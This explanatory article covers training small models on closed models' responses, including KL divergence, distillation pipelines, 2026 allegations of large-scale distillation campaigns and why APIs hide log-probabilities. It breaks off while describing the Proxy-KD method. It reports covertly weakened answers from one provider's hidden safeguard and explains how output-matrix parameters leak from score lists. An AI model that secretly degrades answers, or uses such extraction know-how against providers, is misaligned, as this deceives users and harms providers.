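# Training small models on responses from closed models whose probabilities are hidden

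## What does it mean to train on a closed model's responses?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and costs more to run. In black-box distillation, the student's developer sees only the text that the teacher writes. This is usually the case when the teacher is a closed model, which people can use only through a product or a programming interface (an API). The company behind a closed model keeps its trained parameters, or weights, private, along with most or all of its probabilities. The student is often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

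In a typical case, Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2025) sent 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations to OpenAI's closed model GPT-5-Chat and stored the replies. They then fine-tuned several open-weight models on those replies, meaning they continued training finished models on this smaller, chosen body of text. Three passes through the data took roughly 2,400 updates. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded responses to 500 prompts kept out of training. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model with about 7 billion parameters, rose from 48.7 to 49.2, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

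This procedure required no access to GPT-5-Chat's internals. The developer ends up with 200,000 sampled responses, but not the probabilities the model used to generate them.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

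$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature is $\tau$. When it is near zero, the most likely token is almost always chosen, and raising it makes the choice more random. The software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats both steps until the response ends.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

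$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. Longer products shrink fast (200 tokens at 0.9 each come to less than one in a billion), so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the response's log-probability. A stored response is one draw from an enormous number of possible responses, and its wording doesn't show whether it was a likely one. In white-box distillation, the developer can read the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, while in black-box distillation the developer sees only the token the teacher produced at each position.

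Four distributions recur below. The student is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the parameters that training changes, and the teacher is $\pi_T$. The behaviour distribution, $\mu$, is the one that produced the training responses. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually an earlier copy of the student, that some methods use to measure how far the student has moved. An experimenter with an open teacher controls every setting, so $\mu$ and $\pi_T$ can be the same, but they can differ when the teacher is a closed service.

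Training is on-policy when the responses come from the student as it currently stands, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a student's own responses are on-policy when collected but become off-policy as training changes the student. They use "offline" to mean learning from a fixed collection. The Microsoft students learned only from stored GPT-5-Chat replies, so their training was both off-policy and offline. Whether training is on-policy matters because a student in use has to continue from its own words. If it makes a mistake in a mathematical solution, the teacher's stored solution doesn't contain that mistake and so doesn't show how to recover from it.

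### Two ways to measure the gap

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it gives different answers depending on which of the two does the averaging. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_T(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Reverse KL averages over the student's:

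$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when student and teacher agree exactly, but they penalize different errors when the student is too weak to match the teacher. Forward KL becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often produces. Reverse KL becomes very large if the student often produces something the teacher hardly ever would, but it increases little if the student leaves out some of the kinds of response the teacher gives.

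Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a teacher that has two equal humps, or modes, and a student that can only form a single bell curve. To put numbers on their example, suppose the teacher's humps sit at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A broad student matches the teacher's overall mean of 0 and standard deviation of about 3.2, while a narrow student copies only the right-hand hump.

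| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, covers both humps | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, copies one hump | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is much lower for the broad student, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. The broad student covers the teacher's outputs but puts too much probability in the middle. At 0, where the teacher almost never produces anything, the student's density is about 28 times the teacher's. The narrow student produces only outputs that the teacher would produce, but it misses half of them. Forward KL's tendency is usually called *mode-covering*, and reverse KL's is called *mode-seeking*. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) links the overly diffuse result of mode-covering to a student with limited capacity.

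Language models behave similarly. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) used open T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. When they moved from forward towards reverse KL on a summarisation task, the student's output became less varied and often better, especially at high temperature. The best measure depended on the task. The two-hump picture also has a limit. The mathematical analysis in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, reverse KL spreads the student out just as forward KL does, although the accompanying experiments with large language models found no such spreading on average.

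Only the term $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in forward KL depends on the student, so a developer with a closed teacher can average it over stored teacher responses without knowing how probable each one was. Reverse KL also requires $\log \pi_T(y \mid x)$ for the student's own responses, which the closed service withholds. Chi and colleagues tested this black-box setting in a small experiment, using a teacher with a two-peaked distribution over ten possible outcomes and a student with a bell-shaped distribution, trained only on the teacher's samples. Plain imitation spread the student's probability over all ten outcomes.

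### The two pipelines

Developers mostly turn stored replies into a student in one of two ways. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning on the replies, also known as sequence-level distillation. The training software shows the student a prompt and the teacher's reply, and adjusts the parameters to make that reply more probable. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

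where the average runs over the stored pairs of prompt and reply. The software counts only the reply's tokens; the prompt serves as context. This was the procedure behind the score of 49.2 above.

The other pipeline trains on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs with GPT-5-Chat as the closed teacher. They had the student answer every prompt once before any fine-tuning, then marked the teacher's response as chosen and the student's as rejected. No human or model judged which was better, because they reasoned that a small model's answer before fine-tuning is nearly always worse than a frontier model's. That assumption is plausible for open-ended chat but less safe for easy questions that both models answer well.

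After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the student to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against a frozen reference model, in this case the student after the fine-tuning round. The reference model's probabilities are easy to read because it runs on the developer's own machines. Neither pipeline's loss uses the teacher's probabilities, so both can run with a closed teacher. The pairs do mix sources, though, with the chosen responses coming from the closed service and the rejected ones from an early snapshot of the student.

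### What actually produces the replies

$\mu$ describes the whole closed service, which includes more than the teacher's weights. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two differ in their safeguards, and Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity questions as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests.

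The system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages, is one of the added layers. When tests showed weaker answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic addressed them largely by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and left training changes for future models. Replies collected through the app before and after such an update come from different distributions, even though the weights are identical.

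A provider can also restrict sampling settings. On Amazon's cloud, developers using Claude Fable 5.1 must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and set "top-p" to 0.99 or leave it unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. (Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold the given share of the probability.) These developers therefore cannot sample at a low temperature to see which outputs are most likely.

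Filters and fallbacks can change the author of a reply altogether. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and also for attempts at distillation, so a developer who is gathering training data may set one off by doing exactly that. In Anthropic's apps a flagged request goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Through the API the request fails unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation describes the details:

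- With the default setting, Anthropic's servers choose the replacement model by the type of refusal, and the company does not publish that routing for each model.
- On a streamed request the classifier can interrupt a reply halfway, and the replacement model continues from the partial text. One stored reply can then have two authors.
- After a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the replacement model for about an hour.

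The response names the model that answered and marks any handover to another model, but these labels are stored separately from the text, so a data set that keeps only the text loses them. Evaluators ran into this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the tool logged the switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task.

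Providers may also route prompts for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on user behaviour, so the same prompt may reach different models in different months. Responses can also depend on the account, since OpenAI reduces refusals on cybersecurity requests for customers with approved access.

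The model behind a name can also change over time. OpenAI offers dated snapshots of many models so that developers can keep behaviour constant, but it lists none for `chat-latest`, the name that points to the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new model behind that name on June 24, October 7 and November 24. A developer who collected responses under this name from early June to December sampled at least four models.

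OpenAI announced those changes, but developers learn of other changes late or not at all. Fable 5 originally had a further safeguard, for requests about building frontier AI models, that left no trace in the response. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity) or light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after a day of protest from researchers. Until then, anyone storing answers on that subject could have unknowingly stored deliberately weakened ones.

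Bugs have the same effect. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's output. According to InfoQ (2025), one was a routing error involving the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and another disrupted the choice of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic did not close its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), until September 17.

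A data set gathered from such a service is a sample from a mixture:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\mu_k(y \mid x)$$

Each $\mu_k$ is one configuration of weights, prompt, settings and filters, and $w_k(x)$ is the share of replies to prompt $x$ that came from it. The shares depend on the prompt because routers and classifiers act on it. The mixture may be close to a single model for everyday chat collected in one week from a dated snapshot. It will be much further from a single model for questions about security or biology, or for replies collected over half a year under a moving name. Even if the company released the weights, the developer would also need to know which configuration produced each stored reply to calculate its probability.

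Researchers usually measure these effects with open teachers, whose probabilities they can read and whose settings they can keep fixed, so applying their results to closed teachers takes some care. What does a student's training lose when nobody outside the company knows $\mu$? How has training on closed models' responses changed the safety, habits and opinions of open-weight models?

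## How widespread is the practice?

Open-weight developers began training on closed models' responses in 2023, and their early work is easy to trace because they published their data sets. Commercial labs usually release a model's weights but not its training data. Most of what the public knows about their use of closed models' responses comes from the American companies and government agencies that accuse them of it.

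### The data sets of 2023

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) traces the trend to Alpaca, followed soon after by Vicuna. For Alpaca, Stanford researchers had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on them. Vicuna's makers gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, so the responses came from whatever OpenAI had been serving to thousands of users since the product's launch. Microsoft's Orca used system prompts that told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, which gave the student model more to imitate than a bare answer. All three projects used sequence-level distillation, and none ranked the responses against alternatives.

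*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended the practice to preference data on a large scale. It took 63,967 prompts from six public data sets and, for each one, collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. Three of the 17 were closed (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Bard). If every model had the same chance of selection, closed models wrote about 18% of the 255,864 responses, and about 58% of the prompts have at least one response from a closed model. The indirect share is larger, because at least seven of the fourteen open-weight models in the pool, including Alpaca and Vicuna, had been trained on text from OpenAI's models.

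GPT-4 graded all four responses to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Since GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes graded its own responses. Cui and colleagues used the scores to train UltraRM, a reward model that predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer. A version trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the same response as human annotators about 67% of the time across four other data sets, compared with 50% for guessing, so GPT-4's preferences were a usable but rough substitute for people's.

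Hugging Face's Zephyr combined both pipelines. The team started with UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalisation mistakes and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on those, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest average score from GPT-4 as the chosen response and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. On MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, ahead of Meta's much larger Llama 2 Chat 70B at 6.86 and behind GPT-4 at 8.99. The scores are somewhat biased towards Zephyr, because GPT-4 graded the test and had also chosen the responses Zephyr was trained to prefer.

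*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's orca_dpo_pairs as always using GPT-4's response as the chosen one and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's response as the rejected one, so no judge is needed. Chen and colleagues did the same in SODA, with GPT-5-Chat instead of GPT-4.

| Data set or model | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them | Size | What developers trained on it |
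|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 (closed) | Nobody | 52,000 pairs of instruction and answer | LLaMA 7B |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT (closed) | Nobody | About 70,000 conversations | LLaMA models |
| Orca | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (both closed) | Nobody | About 5 million and 1 million responses | LLaMA 13B |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, 3 of them closed | GPT-4 | 255,864 responses | UltraRM, later Zephyr |
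| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 (chosen), a 13B Llama model (rejected) | Nobody; authorship set the label | About 13,000 pairs | Intel's NeuralChat 7B |
| Zephyr | GPT-3.5-turbo, then UltraFeedback's pool | GPT-4 | About 200,000 dialogues and 64,000 pairs | Mistral 7B |

Every closed model in the table is now far behind the frontier, but these data sets have remained in use as training material. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used 50,000 samples from UltraFeedback to prepare six open-weight models for their experiments.

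### Which open projects changed teachers?

The projects that publish their post-training data have since moved much of the work to open-weight teachers. Tülu 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, still used GPT-4o to generate many of its fine-tuning responses and to judge its preference pairs, in a pipeline modelled on UltraFeedback. A year later, the institute built the preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from two open-weight Qwen3 models. The 32-billion-parameter model generated the chosen responses, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model generated the rejected ones. OpenAI models were still used to make the data for the chat version.

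Hugging Face made a similar change in 2025. It used the same pairing of a large and a small Qwen3 for SmolLM3's reasoning mode, but reused Tülu 3's preference pairs for ordinary chat. Much of the reasoning text in Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data, also from 2025, came from DeepSeek-R1.

UltraFeedback also has a successor of this kind. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pool of 30 models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The families it names, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, are all open-weight. The researchers generated the responses with vLLM, a program for running downloaded models, so they could have recorded the log-probability of every response as they generated it. Cui and colleagues could not do this for GPT-4 or Bard.

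Reasoning models gave developers a strong reason to switch from closed teachers to open ones. Closed services usually show only a summary of a model's reasoning or none at all, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 output theirs in full. The open models' licences are also less restrictive. DeepSeek released R1 under terms that expressly permit distillation, which OpenAI's terms do not.

Using an open teacher doesn't necessarily end the dependence on closed ones. Tülu 3 is in ActiveUltraFeedback's pool, so some of GPT-4o's traits may reach a new student through it. Researchers also still use closed teachers openly, as Chi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did with GPT-5-Chat.

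### What the terms of service forbid

For years, OpenAI has barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have similar rules. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to non-commercial research partly because of OpenAI's rule. Providers object to competitors distilling their models without permission, not to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier labs routinely apply to their own models.

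Such contracts bind the customer who accepted them, but it is less clear that they bind someone who downloads a public data set of replies or buys stored conversations from a reseller. An American open-weight lab that follows the rules cannot use the strongest teachers, while a foreign lab that buys access through resellers may face little penalty for breaking them. This disparity is the best argument for letting American open-weight labs distil closed models too. The argument is weaker where a good open teacher is available under a permissive licence, as is now true for much reasoning data, and stronger for coding agents and tool use, where closed models are furthest ahead.

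### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with support from industry partners. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers.

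Other companies made related complaints that month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google described a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. By April the White House had made a similar accusation in a memo, quoted by ASIS International, that described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

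Anthropic's figures then grew by an order of magnitude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven labs.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
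| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

These numbers are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count are fewer than the 200,000 replies that Chi and colleagues collected for one research paper. On that evidence alone, DeepSeek's data set was modest, but the September count for DeepSeek is about 80 times as large as the February one.

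An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and several labs had Claude grade other models' outputs, which is the judge role in the UltraFeedback table. Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, but it has much less direct evidence of what a lab then used for training. It nonetheless states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

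One of Anthropic's September allegations is that Moonshot silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as those of its own Kimi model, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from coding tools. If so, developers who never used Claude may have unknowingly trained on its responses if they collected "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" responses through those companies' services. Developers can avoid this risk by downloading the weights and running the models locally.

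The trade in stored conversations makes it even harder to tell how widespread the practice is, because a lab can train on a closed model's responses without ever contacting the service. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged from other people's use of Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes these purchases as much harder to stop than campaigns that query the service directly.

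The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

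Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1's release in January. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which others.

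The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. If a company mistook a legitimate customer for a distiller, the customer would store altered responses that weren't labeled as such.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort to obtain reasoning that the company hides from users. The effort was first visible in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in late July, and 15,000 users by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security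 reasons. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American charges on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, it said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply. The ministry is right that distillation is widely used, but that doesn't answer the specific claims about fraudulent accounts, which are what would break the rules.

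### Have the defences worked?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, based on what the company calls early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower version of the figure, a reduction in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". That version doesn't measure ordinary final answers, the kind of data used to train Alpaca and Zephyr. The estimate also counts only what Anthropic can detect, so it would miss a lab that had moved to a better-hidden route or to another company's model.

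Student models seem to do worse when they are trained without the teacher's full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's own tests, in which a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the programming problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one distilled from summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Controlled results with a closed teacher are rare, and this one was possible because Anthropic owns the model. It suggests that hiding the reasoning reduces what a distiller gains but still leaves a capable student. 许 does not give the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries.

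Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. It competes with the labs it accuses, and in its February post it used the allegations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But its defences have also cost it money. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

### How much did the accused labs gain?

The sources disagree most about how widespread the practice is. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that is weak evidence, because a large number of requests doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them. The agencies point out, more convincingly, that DeepSeek's widely quoted training bill of $5.6 million leaves out whatever it spent to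 acquire data from other companies' models.

In written testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models to advance their own research, but called distillation "far from the only factor" behind their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts with the national-security argument that export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power and looking for ways to compensate.

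Toner's position fits the public evidence best. Anthropic's detailed and repeated findings are hard to explain if the accused labs did no large-scale distillation. To support their much stronger claim, the agencies would need either data from the labs' training runs or a comparison of the same model trained with and without the closed models' responses, and only the labs could supply either.

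## Can the hidden probabilities be estimated from samples?

A developer can estimate a few of a closed model's probabilities by sampling it many times and counting how often each wording appears. This works for the first few words of a reply, but too few samples match beyond that to estimate the probability of a whole reply of ordinary length. The usual substitute is a surrogate, an open model trained on the closed model's text, whose probabilities the developer can read.

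### What the APIs return

OpenAI's API can return the log-probabilities of each token in a reply and of the most likely alternatives. A forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability options from any request that uses reasoning, the hidden working that a model writes before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, and requests can then include these options.

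Anthropic returns no log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores any request for log-probabilities and allows only one reply per call.

Google has changed more than once whether Gemini models return log-probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Flash returned them, but a developer in the thread *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily cap after three calls. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) then announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message saying that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, which had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got log-probabilities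 only from older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* scheduled the 2.5 models for retirement on October 16, 2026. These threads don't settle what Google's later models return.

Even a service that returns log-probabilities gives them only for text its model has just written. A developer can add them up to get the log-probability of a stored teacher reply, but can't get the teacher's log-probability for a student's reply, which is needed to estimate reverse KL.

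Reasoning adds another obstacle. If $r$ is the hidden reasoning, the probability of the visible reply is a sum over everything the model might have thought first:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_r \mu(r \mid x)\,\mu(y \mid x, r)$$

Log-probabilities for the visible tokens would give only $\mu(y \mid x, r)$ for the one line of reasoning $r$ that the model followed. OpenAI's *Create a model response* provides the reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, so the developer can't read $r$ either.

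### Why do providers withhold them?

The API documentation mostly states the limits without explaining them, so the motives have to be inferred. The commercial motive is to make distillation harder, because a student model may learn more from full probability distributions than from text alone.

Lim, Kim and colleagues found some evidence in *GrayKD* that this extra information matters. They trained a student of 360 million parameters, SmolLM2-360M, either on text from the closed model GPT-4o-mini or on the probabilities of a much weaker open teacher with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored replies on five test sets by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Training on GPT-4o-mini's text gave an average score of 23.59. Two of the three methods that used the open teacher's probabilities did better, at 26.11 and 25.49, but the third, ordinary distillation, scored 22.65. The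 test somewhat favours the open teacher, because they had fine-tuned it on human answers from the same collection as one of the test sets.

There is a security reason as well. A model's last layer multiplies an internal vector $h$, typically a few thousand numbers long, by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one score for every token in a much larger vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

All possible score lists therefore lie in a space with no more dimensions than $h$. An attacker who collects enough full lists can work out the dimension of $h$ and recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates. An API that returns only the top few scores leaks less, but it still leaks if users can raise the scores of chosen tokens, because an attacker can then push one token after another into the visible list.

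### What repeated sampling costs

Suppose a closed model begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" 20% of the time. A developer can send the prompt $n$ times and count. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} = 0.02$$

for 400 draws, and halving it takes four times as many. Rare tokens cost more. To estimate a probability of 0.001 to within 10% of its value takes about 100,000 draws. If a token never appears in $n$ draws, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about $3/n$. That sets no lower limit on its logarithm, which is what the KL formulas use.

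The calculation assumes that draws are independent, but Anthropic's text watermark may break that assumption. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number, to settle low-stakes word choices. If those preceding words are the same in every draw, the key may favour the same choice each time, in which case more draws won't remove the error. Hidden reasoning might vary the context enough to prevent this, but Anthropic's description doesn't settle whether it does. All recent Claude models carry the watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

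Whole replies are out of reach. Take a reply of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7 per token (0.7 nats, in the unit for natural logarithms), so that a typical token has a probability of about one half. The reply's probability is

$$e^{-0.7 \times 200} = e^{-140} \approx 10^{-61}$$

The developer has one copy of this reply and will never draw a second. That copy is no use for estimating the reply's probability. If the reply appeared once in a million draws, the estimate would be one in a million, which is too high by 55 orders of magnitude.

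### Can a developer go token by token?

A developer could in principle estimate each token's probability separately and multiply the results. For a 200-token reply, 400 draws at each position would take 80,000 draws in total. If every token has a probability of one half, the reply's probability is near $10^{-61}$. Each estimated logarithm then has a standard error of about 0.05, and these errors combine to about 0.7 over the reply. The final estimate would typically be off by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a number this small.

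The method requires an interface that accepts the beginning of a reply and samples what comes next. Without one, the developer has to start from the prompt each time and keep only the draws that match the stored reply so far. If each token in the stored reply has a probability of one half, then on average 25 of 400 draws match the first four tokens and fewer than one matches the first nine.

Anthropic used to let developers write the start of Claude's reply (prefilling). Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support this, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that those two models reject such requests. OpenAI's older Completions endpoint continued whatever text it received, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't support it. OpenAI's newer interface treats text in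 the assistant's role as an earlier turn of the conversation. A developer can still paste an unfinished reply into the prompt and ask the model to continue it, but changing the prompt this way gives a different distribution.

Sampling would be expensive even if providers reopened this route. OpenAI's list price for *GPT-6 Astra* is $50 per million output tokens. If the model spends 1,000 tokens reasoning before each visible word, 400 draws at one position cost $20. Repeating this at every position in 200,000 replies of 200 tokens each, a data set the size of the one Chi and colleagues collected, would cost $800 million.

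### Fitting a surrogate

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried the surrogate route with a method called Proxy-KD. Their closed teacher was GPT-4, the surrogate (or proxy) was the open model Llama-2-70B, and the students were Llama models with 7 billion parameters. They started with a million GPT-4 replies and went through four steps:

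1. They fine-tuned the proxy on 100,000 replies as a warm-up.
2. They aligned it with GPT-4 on another 450,000, combining further fine-tuning with DPO. GPT-4's reply was the chosen response in each pair and the proxy's own was the rejected one. They repeated this for 16 rounds, with the proxy from the previous round as the reference model.
3. They ran the proxy over the remaining 450,000 replies and read its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
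4. They trained the student to imitate GPT-4's text and, at the same time, to match the proxy's probabilities under forward KL.

The KL term has a weight for each reply, meant to reduce the proxy's influence where it fits GPT-4 badly:

$$w(x,y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_p(y \mid x) - m}{s}\right)$$

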